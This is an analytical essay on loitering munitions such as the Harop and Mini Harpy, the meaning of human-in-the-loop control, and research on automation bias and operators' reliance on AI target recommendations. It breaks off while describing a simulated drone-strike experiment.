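# Automation Bias and Situational Awareness in Human Operators of AI-Enabled Weapons

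## Loitering munitions and what their operators do

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that waits over an area, finds a target with its sensors and destroys it by crashing into it. Newspapers often call it a suicide drone. A reusable armed drone, by contrast, fires a missile and flies home. Unlike with most guided missiles, the people who launch a loitering munition need not know where the target is. They choose an area and a broad kind of target, such as tanks or radars, and the exact place and time of the attack depend on what the munition finds.

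Israeli companies began building loitering munitions in the 1980s to hunt air-defence radars. Since the early 2010s, much of the development has gone into smaller types, often about 10 kg, that infantry can carry. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of how much control people keep over such weapons, cites an estimate that the number of states producing them rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Price helps explain the spread. A Switchblade 300, an American infantry model, probably costs around $50,000, compared with about $140,000 for a Hellfire missile and $32 million for some versions of the Reaper drone that carries it.

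According to their manufacturers, most loitering munitions rely on a person to approve the attack. This operator usually works at a laptop, tablet or console, often many kilometres from the target, and sees it through the munition's camera. The decision then depends on how much the operator trusts the system's output and how well they know what is happening around the weapon.

### One strike, from launch to impact

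The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a convenient example because IAI describes what the operator does at most stages. It is large for a loitering munition. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, the companion to their study, Watts and Bode (2023) give its weight as 135 kg, its range as 200 km and its endurance as nine hours, and list Azerbaijan, India and Turkey among its users.

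Before launch, the crew at a ground control station programs a holding area into the Harop munition. The Harop launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to that area by itself. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help, the operator only checks the munition's position and status from time to time during this flight. The operator can also change the route. The Harop then circles in the holding area. If several are circling, the operator picks one to search and attack while monitoring the rest.

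The operator then directs the chosen Harop to the target area and watches its video. The machine's contribution to the search is less clear. *HAROP* (2025), IAI's current brochure, describes the munition as seeking, locating and identifying targets and planning an attack route, but does not separate the operator's share of this work from the software's. In IAI's longer description of a strike, the operator selects the target on the video image.

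Some other weapons detect a possible target first and then prompt the operator. The Mini Harpy, a smaller IAI munition, carries both a camera and a seeker that detects radar signals. When the seeker detects a radar, it can direct the camera to the source so the operator can inspect the target and approve an attack. The prompt means only that something matches the profile in the weapon's memory. The operator must then use the camera to determine whether the object actually is that kind of target and whether civilians are nearby.

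Once the operator approves an attack, the Harop tracks the target and dives on its own, then detonates on impact. Its claimed accuracy is under one metre, meaning that half of all hits should fall within that distance of the aim point. The operator can still abort the attack until seconds before the strike, according to an IAI source in Vayu Aerospace's undated trade article *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*. After an abort, the Harop climbs away and can attack again. The operator can also send a second Harop to film the damage after a hit.

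Bode and Watts identify four points in this sequence at which the operator has control: choosing the area, altering the flight path, inspecting the target before authorising the attack, and aborting. Only inspecting and aborting concern a particular target, and both depend on the video image and a working data link.

IAI's older Harpy shares the Harop's launch canisters and control shelter, but has a radar seeker and no camera. After launch, it flies to its loitering area, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of known air-defence radars, and dives on a match. Nobody approves the individual attack. The person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and the Harpy selects which one. It breaks off an attack only if the radar goes silent, and then returns to its loiter pattern. It cannot detect other reasons to abort, such as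 a bus stopping beside the target, which a Harop operator could see and act on.

IAI advertises the Harpy NG as "fully autonomous" in its *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025). In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, listed Harpy-class munitions and the Patriot air-defence system among weapons that can engage a target without a person pulling the trigger on each shot. However, IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts consider it unclear whether any armed force has used such weapons in their autonomous mode.

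Some analysts cited in the catalogue say the Harop, too, can attack on its own by homing in on radar signals. This conflicts with IAI's account, which seems to fit the hardware better. Both the brochure and the catalogue list only daylight and infrared cameras as the Harop's sensors, and a weapon cannot home in on a radar without a seeker that receives its signal. The analysts may have applied the Harpy's description to the Harop, or may be describing a different version.

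### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only if a person approves, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a lost connection, the first weapon does not attack and the target may escape, but the second attacks anyway. A Harpy in its autonomous mode fits neither description and is usually called "out of the loop".

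Not everyone sorts weapons this way. Bode and Watts present a five-level scale, based on work by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, that classes human approval of machine-identified targets as "on the loop", but elsewhere in the same study they call such approval a human-in-the-loop principle. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. So when a government or manufacturer claims a human is in the loop, it helps to ask what the weapon does if the operator does not respond.

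A single weapon can also move between categories. IAI's product page for the Mini Harpy lists "man in the loop" and fully autonomous operation as options. The operator searches by camera and approves the attack if the target emits no signal, as with a parked truck, but the munition can do the targeting itself against a radar. When IAI announced the weapon in 2019, Janes, the defence publisher, quoted a company statement that it locks on to a threat and attacks, while the operator can halt the attack at any stage, which makes the operator a human on the loop. The same munition could fly one sortie in each mode, and its exterior would not show which mode it was using.

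Software can also shift the line between operator control and autonomy. The Switchblade already follows a target once its operator has marked it. Officials at AeroVironment, its maker, said in January 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If so, the operator remains in the loop largely because of a decision about who marks the target, and a later version of the software could change that.

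Supervisory control is a separate idea about how the work is divided. The machine runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. AeroVironment's marketing chief, Steve Gitlin, described this in 2020, saying that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. The Harop operator with one munition searching and several circling does the same on a larger scale. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one person can effectively control up to ten at once. Such an operator might still have to approve every attack, but would have less time for each.

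Time is also the main worry about keeping people merely on the loop. ARI argues that this kind of oversight becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, and wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defences. At 200 knots, the speed given in IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a munition covers roughly 500 metres in five seconds. That may be enough time to press a button, but perhaps not to examine the picture properly.

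### How the operator's judgement can fail

Suppose a munition with target-recognition software is circling over a main road. The software draws a box around a lorry on the operator's screen and labels it a rocket launcher.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of error:

- A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice. The lorry is carrying drainage pipes, which are plain to see on the video, and the operator approves the strike because of the label.
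- An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert. The lorry really is a launcher, but a bus pulls up next to it during the dive. The software gives no warning about buses, and the operator does not abort.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice even when that advice is reliable enough to follow. For example, an operator who saw the software mislabel one lorry last week might dismiss a correct prompt today and let a launcher escape.

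Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means relying on a machine only as far as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. For example, the operator accepts the software's label fairly quickly over open desert at noon, where the software has a good record, but studies the picture for much longer over a town at dusk. The main difficulty is that an accuracy figure from a test range may not hold in other conditions. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Russia or Germany because the landscape differs, and warns that such a system can be wrong while its output still looks confident. Telling operators to be suspicious in general does not solve this, because it would prevent some commission errors but increase algorithm aversion. Operators need to be able to tell a good prompt from a bad one.

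Situational awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Each of these levels has its place in the strike on the road:

- Perception: the operator sees the lorry, a bus some way behind it and a few people at the roadside.
- Understanding: the operator recognises that the people are waiting at a bus stop, a few metres from the lorry.
- Projection: the operator works out that the bus will reach the stop before the munition reaches the lorry, and aborts.

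An operator who thoroughly distrusts the software can still fail to notice the bus, for instance because another munition's video needed attention at that moment. But automation bias and poor situational awareness worsen each other. An operator who accepts the software's label as settled has less reason to keep watching the road.

### What the machine does in fielded weapons

Much of the public information about autonomy in these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. Watts and Bode's catalogue, dated April 2023, compiles the public information on 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. Eight of the weapons are Israeli and four are American. At least 16 states have acquired weapons on the list. Three of the 24 are mainly for attacking radars, eight for armoured vehicles and 13 for people and light vehicles. Watts and Bode drew on brochures, defence ministries' statements,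 press reports, earlier catalogues and social media. They included a few weapons that never entered service. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used widely in Ukraine, because data were scarce and because it flies to stored coordinates and so may not count as a loitering munition.

Automation is most common in navigation, and all 24 weapons appear to have some form of it. Automated target recognition is rarer. Makers or other sources attribute some form of it to at least eight of the weapons, including both Switchblades and the Turkish Kargu-2, but Watts and Bode could not verify these claims. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two weapons, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

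Makers widely advertise lock-on, in which the munition keeps following a target that a person has marked. This feature also accounts for some of their grander claims about autonomy. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". WB Group offers a fully autonomous attack mode for the Warmate, also against a selected target. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, observes that the autonomy companies promote often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that an operator has identified.

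IAI's autumn 2025 brochures still advertise both autonomous functions and human control. IAI says the Mini Harpy can automatically search for and engage stationary and moving targets of all types, but also lists a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. For the Harop, it lists both autonomous platform operation and attack with a man in the loop. Because these are sales materials describing what the weapons can do, they are not evidence of how any army sets them up.

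It is least clear what happens when the communications link fails. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because an autonomous weapon continues its mission when another would become useless. For a loitering munition, the uncertainty matters most in the final dive, because an onboard tracker can in principle finish a dive on a marked target without the link, but the operator needs the link to abort. An attack that a person approved could therefore become impossible for anyone to stop. IAI advertises the abort feature in both brochures but does not state what the munition does if the connection drops during the dive. The resistance to jamming that IAI claims for the Harop concerns satellite navigation, not the operator's data link.

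It is much harder to establish how loitering munitions have been used than what they are advertised to do. In March 2021, a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2s may have attacked fighters in Libya without immediate human supervision. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, responded that the company's autonomous technology is mostly for navigation, but STM had earlier advertised the weapon as using machine-learning algorithms to strike fixed and moving targets. This would fit evidence given to a British parliamentary committee, cited by Bode and Watts, that manufacturers emphasize autonomy in their marketing and downplay it before bodies such as the United Nations.

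Even better manufacturers' brochures would not show how armed forces use these weapons, because outsiders do not see the rules of engagement. Users may never switch on a munition's target-selection function, or they may use it routinely, and Watts and Bode say they cannot know which. They think many of the weapons have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human intervention, but that most manufacturers still require a person to inspect and approve the target. There is also no public record of how well operators are prepared for this job, and Bode and Watts ask states to share, where appropriate, the level and character of their training.

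## Why operators accept a machine's wrong target

Most research on why people accept wrong advice from machines comes from aviation and medicine, and it began with pilots. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote that people show automation bias when they use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as taking an unlit warning panel as proof that the engines are fine.

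A year later, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed over-reliance on automation as misuse. They distinguished it from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped, and abuse, which is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people who must do the rest of it. On this view, an operator's mistake can begin with whoever designed the job. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. They argued that both come largely from where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices.

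### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people watch less carefully when a machine is watching too. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller numbers. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The flights contained 100 such events.

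Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed on 12 events. It did not announce six of them, and it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments on the other six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

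Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design, and according to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true for the events on which the aid failed, but the total scores in the NASA report were higher with the aid (88.67 out of 100) than without it (83.68). Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If anything, the scoring favoured the students without the aid, because they received no wrong instructions to follow.

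The aid caused new errors, but the students were still better off with it, which is a common pattern. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, found that decision aids improved overall performance in most research, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors they caused.

### What makes people stop checking

The simplest cause is that operators rely on the machine's cue instead of searching for themselves. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft emergency in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each student answered 18 questions, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. With the contrary evidence in front of them, the students mostly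 followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiment had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than considered them and dismissed them. Similarly, an operator who reads "rocket launcher" on the screen may never look for signs that the object is actually drainage pipes.

People also make mistakes when the evidence is in front of them, so failing to look cannot be the whole explanation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in all. In one of these, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. They could all see the image, but the suggestion seems to have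 changed how they read it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Another study in the review, by Agudo and colleagues, found that people agreed with wrong AI advice more often if they saw it before forming their own view. On a targeting screen, a box and label that appear along with the vehicle leave the operator no time to form a view first.

In two of Skitka's other scenarios, a computer and the gauges in a car or a nuclear reactor disagreed about whether there was trouble, and people tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, this tendency was stronger when doing nothing might release radiation. It may also affect weapons operators, because a prompt to strike calls for action and often comes with a warning about what an enemy launcher will do if it survives. However, nobody in these scenarios had to kill anyone, and having to do so could make operators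 more reluctant to act.

Another cause is competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people with several tasks give less attention to the one the machine seems to have under control. The evidence for this is mixed. In the flight experiment, students with the aid did not follow the moving target any better than the others or find the work easier, so it is unclear where any spare attention went. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to check. They therefore put more weight on mental load than on the number of tasks. But mental load does not always predict errors either. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, neither interruptions nor more complex cases increased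 errors, though the researchers had expected both to. An operator with one munition and a poor picture may therefore be as prone to automation bias as an operator with five munitions.

Operators also check less carefully after long runs without errors. An operator who checks 200 correct prompts in a row learns that checking changes nothing. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people caught far fewer of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Early impressions also affect reliance. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. Even senior people can become complacent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 2016 email in which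 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, admitted that he got so comfortable with the company's Autopilot while testing it that he drove past exits, absorbed in emails and calls.

Checking also takes time and effort, and people try to save both. Romeo and Conti report an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made people work harder before they could use an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide before seeing it. People then accepted wrong advice less often, but they liked and trusted these versions of the system less than ones that simply explained the advice. In another study in the review, the AI's answer influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision. Explanations from the machine often fail to help, partly because reading them is more work and partly because people take having an explanation at all as a sign of quality. For an operator watching a dive,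 checking also uses up the time left to abort.

The last cause is a feeling that the machine shares the responsibility. In the flight experiment, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the sample was only 39 people, and the experiment did not prove whether the feeling or the errors came first. In a follow-up, Skitka found no significant difference between 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, and participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

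Reminding operators that the decision is theirs may not be enough to make them check the machine's target. In *Check the box!*, an experiment in which 93 people chose between job applicants with an AI dashboard, participants who were told they were responsible made about 15 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 in the control group. Those who were instead told that the system made errors made 22. The participants did not risk a court martial, so the result may not fully apply to soldiers. Romeo and Conti also conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy.

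Organisations can make operators more likely to accept a wrong target. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Managers were more willing to believe that hundreds of people had turned to theft than that the system was wrong. An operator in such an organisation who doubts the software has to persuade superiors as well as reject what the screen shows.

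The later reviews confirm much of the early work, including the role of trust and mental load. Romeo and Conti find that professional experience is the best protection, although it is far from complete, as the radiologists show. Three of the 35 studies they reviewed, including one with 124 police officers, found no automation bias. People in these studies mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed. An operator who expects to find launchers on a road might therefore readily accept a wrong "launcher" label and question a correct "civilian" one. The problem persists with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed wrong diagnostic advice from a state-of-the-art language model.

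### The error rate of operator and machine together

Whether all this makes a weapon's crew worse overall depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *m* the share of its errors that the operator accepts, and *o* the share of its correct advice that the operator rejects. The share of decisions that come out wrong is then

E = (1 − a)m + a·o

The first term represents wrong advice that operators accept, which automation bias increases. The second represents correct advice that they reject, which algorithm aversion increases. The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

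In the flight experiment, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Its users went along with about 53% of its failures and got 5.6% of the other events wrong. Their overall error rate was therefore E = 0.12 × 0.53 + 0.88 × 0.056, or about 11%, compared with 16% for the students who worked alone.

A more accurate machine can make operators less careful and still reduce the total number of wrong targets they accept. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers 1,000 pieces of advice.

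| Software | a | m | o | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 7.5% |
| Large upgrade | 98% | 80% | 2% | 16 | 20 | 3.6% |
| Small upgrade | 92% | 80% | 3% | 64 | 28 | 9.2% |
| Large upgrade, unfamiliar terrain | 80% | 80% | 2% | 160 | 16 | 17.6% |

With the large upgrade, operators accept 80% of the software's errors instead of 30%, but the software makes so few errors that E falls by half. With the small upgrade, they also accept 80%, and E rises. Leaving aside correct advice that operators reject, E rises when *m* grows by a larger factor than the software's error rate shrinks. The large upgrade cuts the error rate to a fifth, so *m* would have to grow more than fivefold from 30% to raise E, but *m* cannot exceed 100%. The small upgrade cuts the error rate only from 10% to 8%, so E rises if *m* exceeds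 37.5%.

The last row is the most worrying for weapons because operators who keep the habits they formed on familiar ground make more than twice the errors they made with the old version.

E also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are worse than others. Destroying a bus counts the same as letting a launcher escape. A commander who considers destroying the bus much worse should give the first term more weight, and the large upgrade would then look slightly less impressive in unfamiliar surroundings than the table implies. It would still be an improvement over familiar ground, because there it also roughly halves the wrong advice accepted.

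### What "95% accurate" means for a flagged vehicle

The accuracy that matters to an operator is how often a flag is right, and this can be very different from the figure in a brochure. Suppose that 1% of the vehicles in view are military, and that the software flags 95% of these but also 5% of the civilian ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles:

- 100 are military, and the software flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are civilian, and the software flags 495 of them.

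The operator therefore sees 590 flagged vehicles, of which only 95, or about 16%, are military. The software is still 95% accurate, because it classified 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are so many more civilian vehicles than military ones.

In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *t* the share of military vehicles that the software flags and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it flags, the chance that a flagged vehicle is military is

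pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If half the vehicles in view are military, a vehicle that the software flags as military has a 95% chance of being so. With the same software, that chance falls to 68% if a tenth of the vehicles are military, and to 16% if one in a hundred is. An operator could go from the first situation to the last by moving the search from an armoured column to a road behind the front.

An operator who knows only that the software is "95% accurate" will probably assume that each flag is 95% likely to be right, and will approve far too many. Approving every flag would mean attacking 495 civilian vehicles to hit 95 military ones. The operator need not be lazy or in awe of computers to make this mistake, because relying on the software would be quite reasonable if 95% of its flags were right.

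The example also shows how accurate the operator's own check has to be. The software is 19 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one (95% against 5%). To raise the probability that a flagged vehicle is military from 16% to 95%, the operator viewing the video would have to be about 99 times as likely to judge a vehicle "military" when it is military as when it is civilian. The check must also be independent of the flag. If the label influences what the operator sees, or if the glare that misled the software also misleads the operator, a second look adds much less than it seems to.

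An operator of a loitering munition may not find out that five flags in six are false, because many strikes yield no reliable account of what was in the vehicle. People in an office would soon notice that error rate and might start ignoring every flag.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

One objection to this literature is that "bias" is an unfair name for sensible reliance on a good tool. People don't check a pocket calculator's answers by hand, and a machine would be of little use if they had to verify every output. Anyone who relies on an imperfect tool will sometimes accept one of its errors, so an experimenter who looks only at those errors will find "bias" even in an ideal user.

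In Skitka's scenarios, people did not on average prefer the computer once they knew how reliable each source was, and the students in the flight experiment scored higher with the aid than without it. Romeo and Conti cite work that treats over-reliance as a way of saving mental effort, not simply as misplaced trust. Lyell and Coiera noted that few studies had reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group without the machine. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the machine's advice caused the errors or the cases were just hard.

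Checking a machine's target is worth the time only when the mistakes it prevents matter enough. Suppose one flag in 100 is wrong, and a ten-second look catches half of the errors. The operator must then make 200 checks, which take about 33 minutes, to prevent one mistake on average. Spending that long to avoid one bad film recommendation would be absurd, but it seems very little time to spend preventing an attack that might kill the passengers on a bus, unless the ten-second delays regularly let launchers get away and fire.

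The objection does not apply to all the evidence, because some experiments do include the right comparison. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports an experiment in which 169 students sorted 60 images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. Half the students saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it, so people could mostly have got them right on their own. In two further experiments, students kept making the AI's errors after they moved on to working alone, which is hard to describe as sensible use of a tool.

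The commission errors in the 1999 experiment are also hard to excuse. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and one glance at them would have exposed a wrong instruction. The omission errors are easier to excuse, because catching an unannounced event meant watching everything all the time, which was the work the aid was supposed to save. Even so, the students without the aid, who had the same joystick task, caught nearly all of those events.

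Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also judge reliance against the algorithm's reliability in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which reports their experiment on a military task. Showing that reliance is excessive requires knowing the machine's accuracy in the conditions at hand, including how common real targets are. It also requires showing that the operator could have known better, with contrary evidence available and enough time to use it, and that similar people without the machine would have made the error less often. Finally, more checking would have to reduce total harm, after counting the harm from correct advice that a warier operator would reject or act on too late.

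A single accepted wrong target does not prove that an operator relies too heavily on the machine, since even an operator whose reliance is well calibrated can be expected to accept one occasionally. An operator can also approve 50 correct targets in a row without looking at any of them, and the strike record would show no sign of a problem.

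## Experiments on AI advice and lethal decisions

Strike records rarely show which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or what the operator would have decided without them. Researchers can know both in an experiment, because they write the advice and can ask participants for a decision before showing it. Several teams have run such experiments with military tasks. They report headline rates from about 4% to 67%, but much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

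### A little knowledge of AI

In the largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

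After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation, and their first answer was final.

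Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among people with a modest background, and fell to 16% among people with the most. The average participant's background was close to the level where the rate peaked. The measure of background combined a short quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI products. Horowitz and Kahn see the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are impressed but cannot recognise its limits, and people who know a lot can tell when to check its advice.

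The curve counts a changed answer the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it does not by itself show over-reliance. Some of the people at the peak were correcting their own mistakes. A figure in the appendix shows that, among people who did badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a wrong answer rather than replacing a right one with a wrong one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have used its advice better, as well as less often.

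This result warrants caution because the differences are only five to nine percentage points and very few participants knew much about AI (25 out of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly). AI knowledge was also not randomly assigned, so people with a strong AI background may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the result.

Participants also did barely better than guessing, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

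### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with people who may one day make such decisions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed the same aircraft task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The analysis of automation bias covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

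Those percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 aircraft in the easier rounds and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 520, which is close to the paper's total of 516. The same calculation works for the civilians. The advice was right about half the time, so only about half of these trials included wrong advice.

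Kahn and colleagues also analysed the wrong-advice trials separately, using the 870 with complete data from the two groups. After adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These are the better figures to quote. The cadets' rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), but its interval does not overlap with the civilians' (15.0% to 21.3%).

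The paper's figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. However, they counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as having rejected the advice.

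Most of the cases counted as "aversion" were probably trials in which the first answer was already right and needed no change. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 "aversion" cases make up about 89% of that half. On the same assumption, the civilians' 718 cases make up about 90%. It seems very unlikely that people refused nine out of ten correct corrections. The cadets' first answers are particularly likely to have been right, since they got 77% of the practice aircraft right.

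A rough correction assumes that first answers were right as often as in practice. About 199 of the cadets' 258 trials with correct advice would then have needed no change, so cadets would have refused about 30 of 59 real corrections, or around half. Civilians, who got 52% of the practice aircraft right, would have refused about 300 of 380, or around four-fifths. The practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden information, so the real numbers could be quite different. But the finding that the two groups were equally averse to AI advice, and the paper's claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias, should carry little weight until someone recounts the trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

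### Whether West Point made the difference

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice looks real, but it is much less clear that their education caused it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were in common use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' stronger AI background reflects greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Because the two groups' survey dates do not overlap, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from that of the date. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, three more years of exposure could have made civilians either more or less reliant on AI.

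Skill is another possible explanation. A cadet who can identify the aircraft has less reason to be swayed than a civilian who is guessing almost at random. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, and those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. But five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably does not fully account for the difference in skill between the groups.

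The groups differ in other ways too. All the cadets attend an American academy, West Point, while the civilians came from nine countries. West Point selects its students, who expect to command soldiers and may have tried harder. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. Showing that training reduced the errors would require assigning people to military training at random, which nobody did. In the adjusted analysis, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which also fits poorly with the training explanation. Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove training was the cause.

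I find the most persuasive sign of calibrated reliance elsewhere in the paper.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). For civilians, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high without explaining why, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the levels. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the cadets were responding to them. But advice from both advisers was right only half the time. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they knew about testing, and an exaggerated claim about testing would presumably have swayed them too.

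The experiment could measure only commission errors. When no advice came, participants had no second chance to answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert. In the road-strike example, the task resembles the wrong label on the lorry, but nothing in it corresponds to the bus that pulls up during the dive.

### Simulated drone strikes

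The aircraft task requires an identification but no decision to fire. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to decide whether to launch a missile. They ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online.

Participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire. There were 12 such trials. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that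 sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths.

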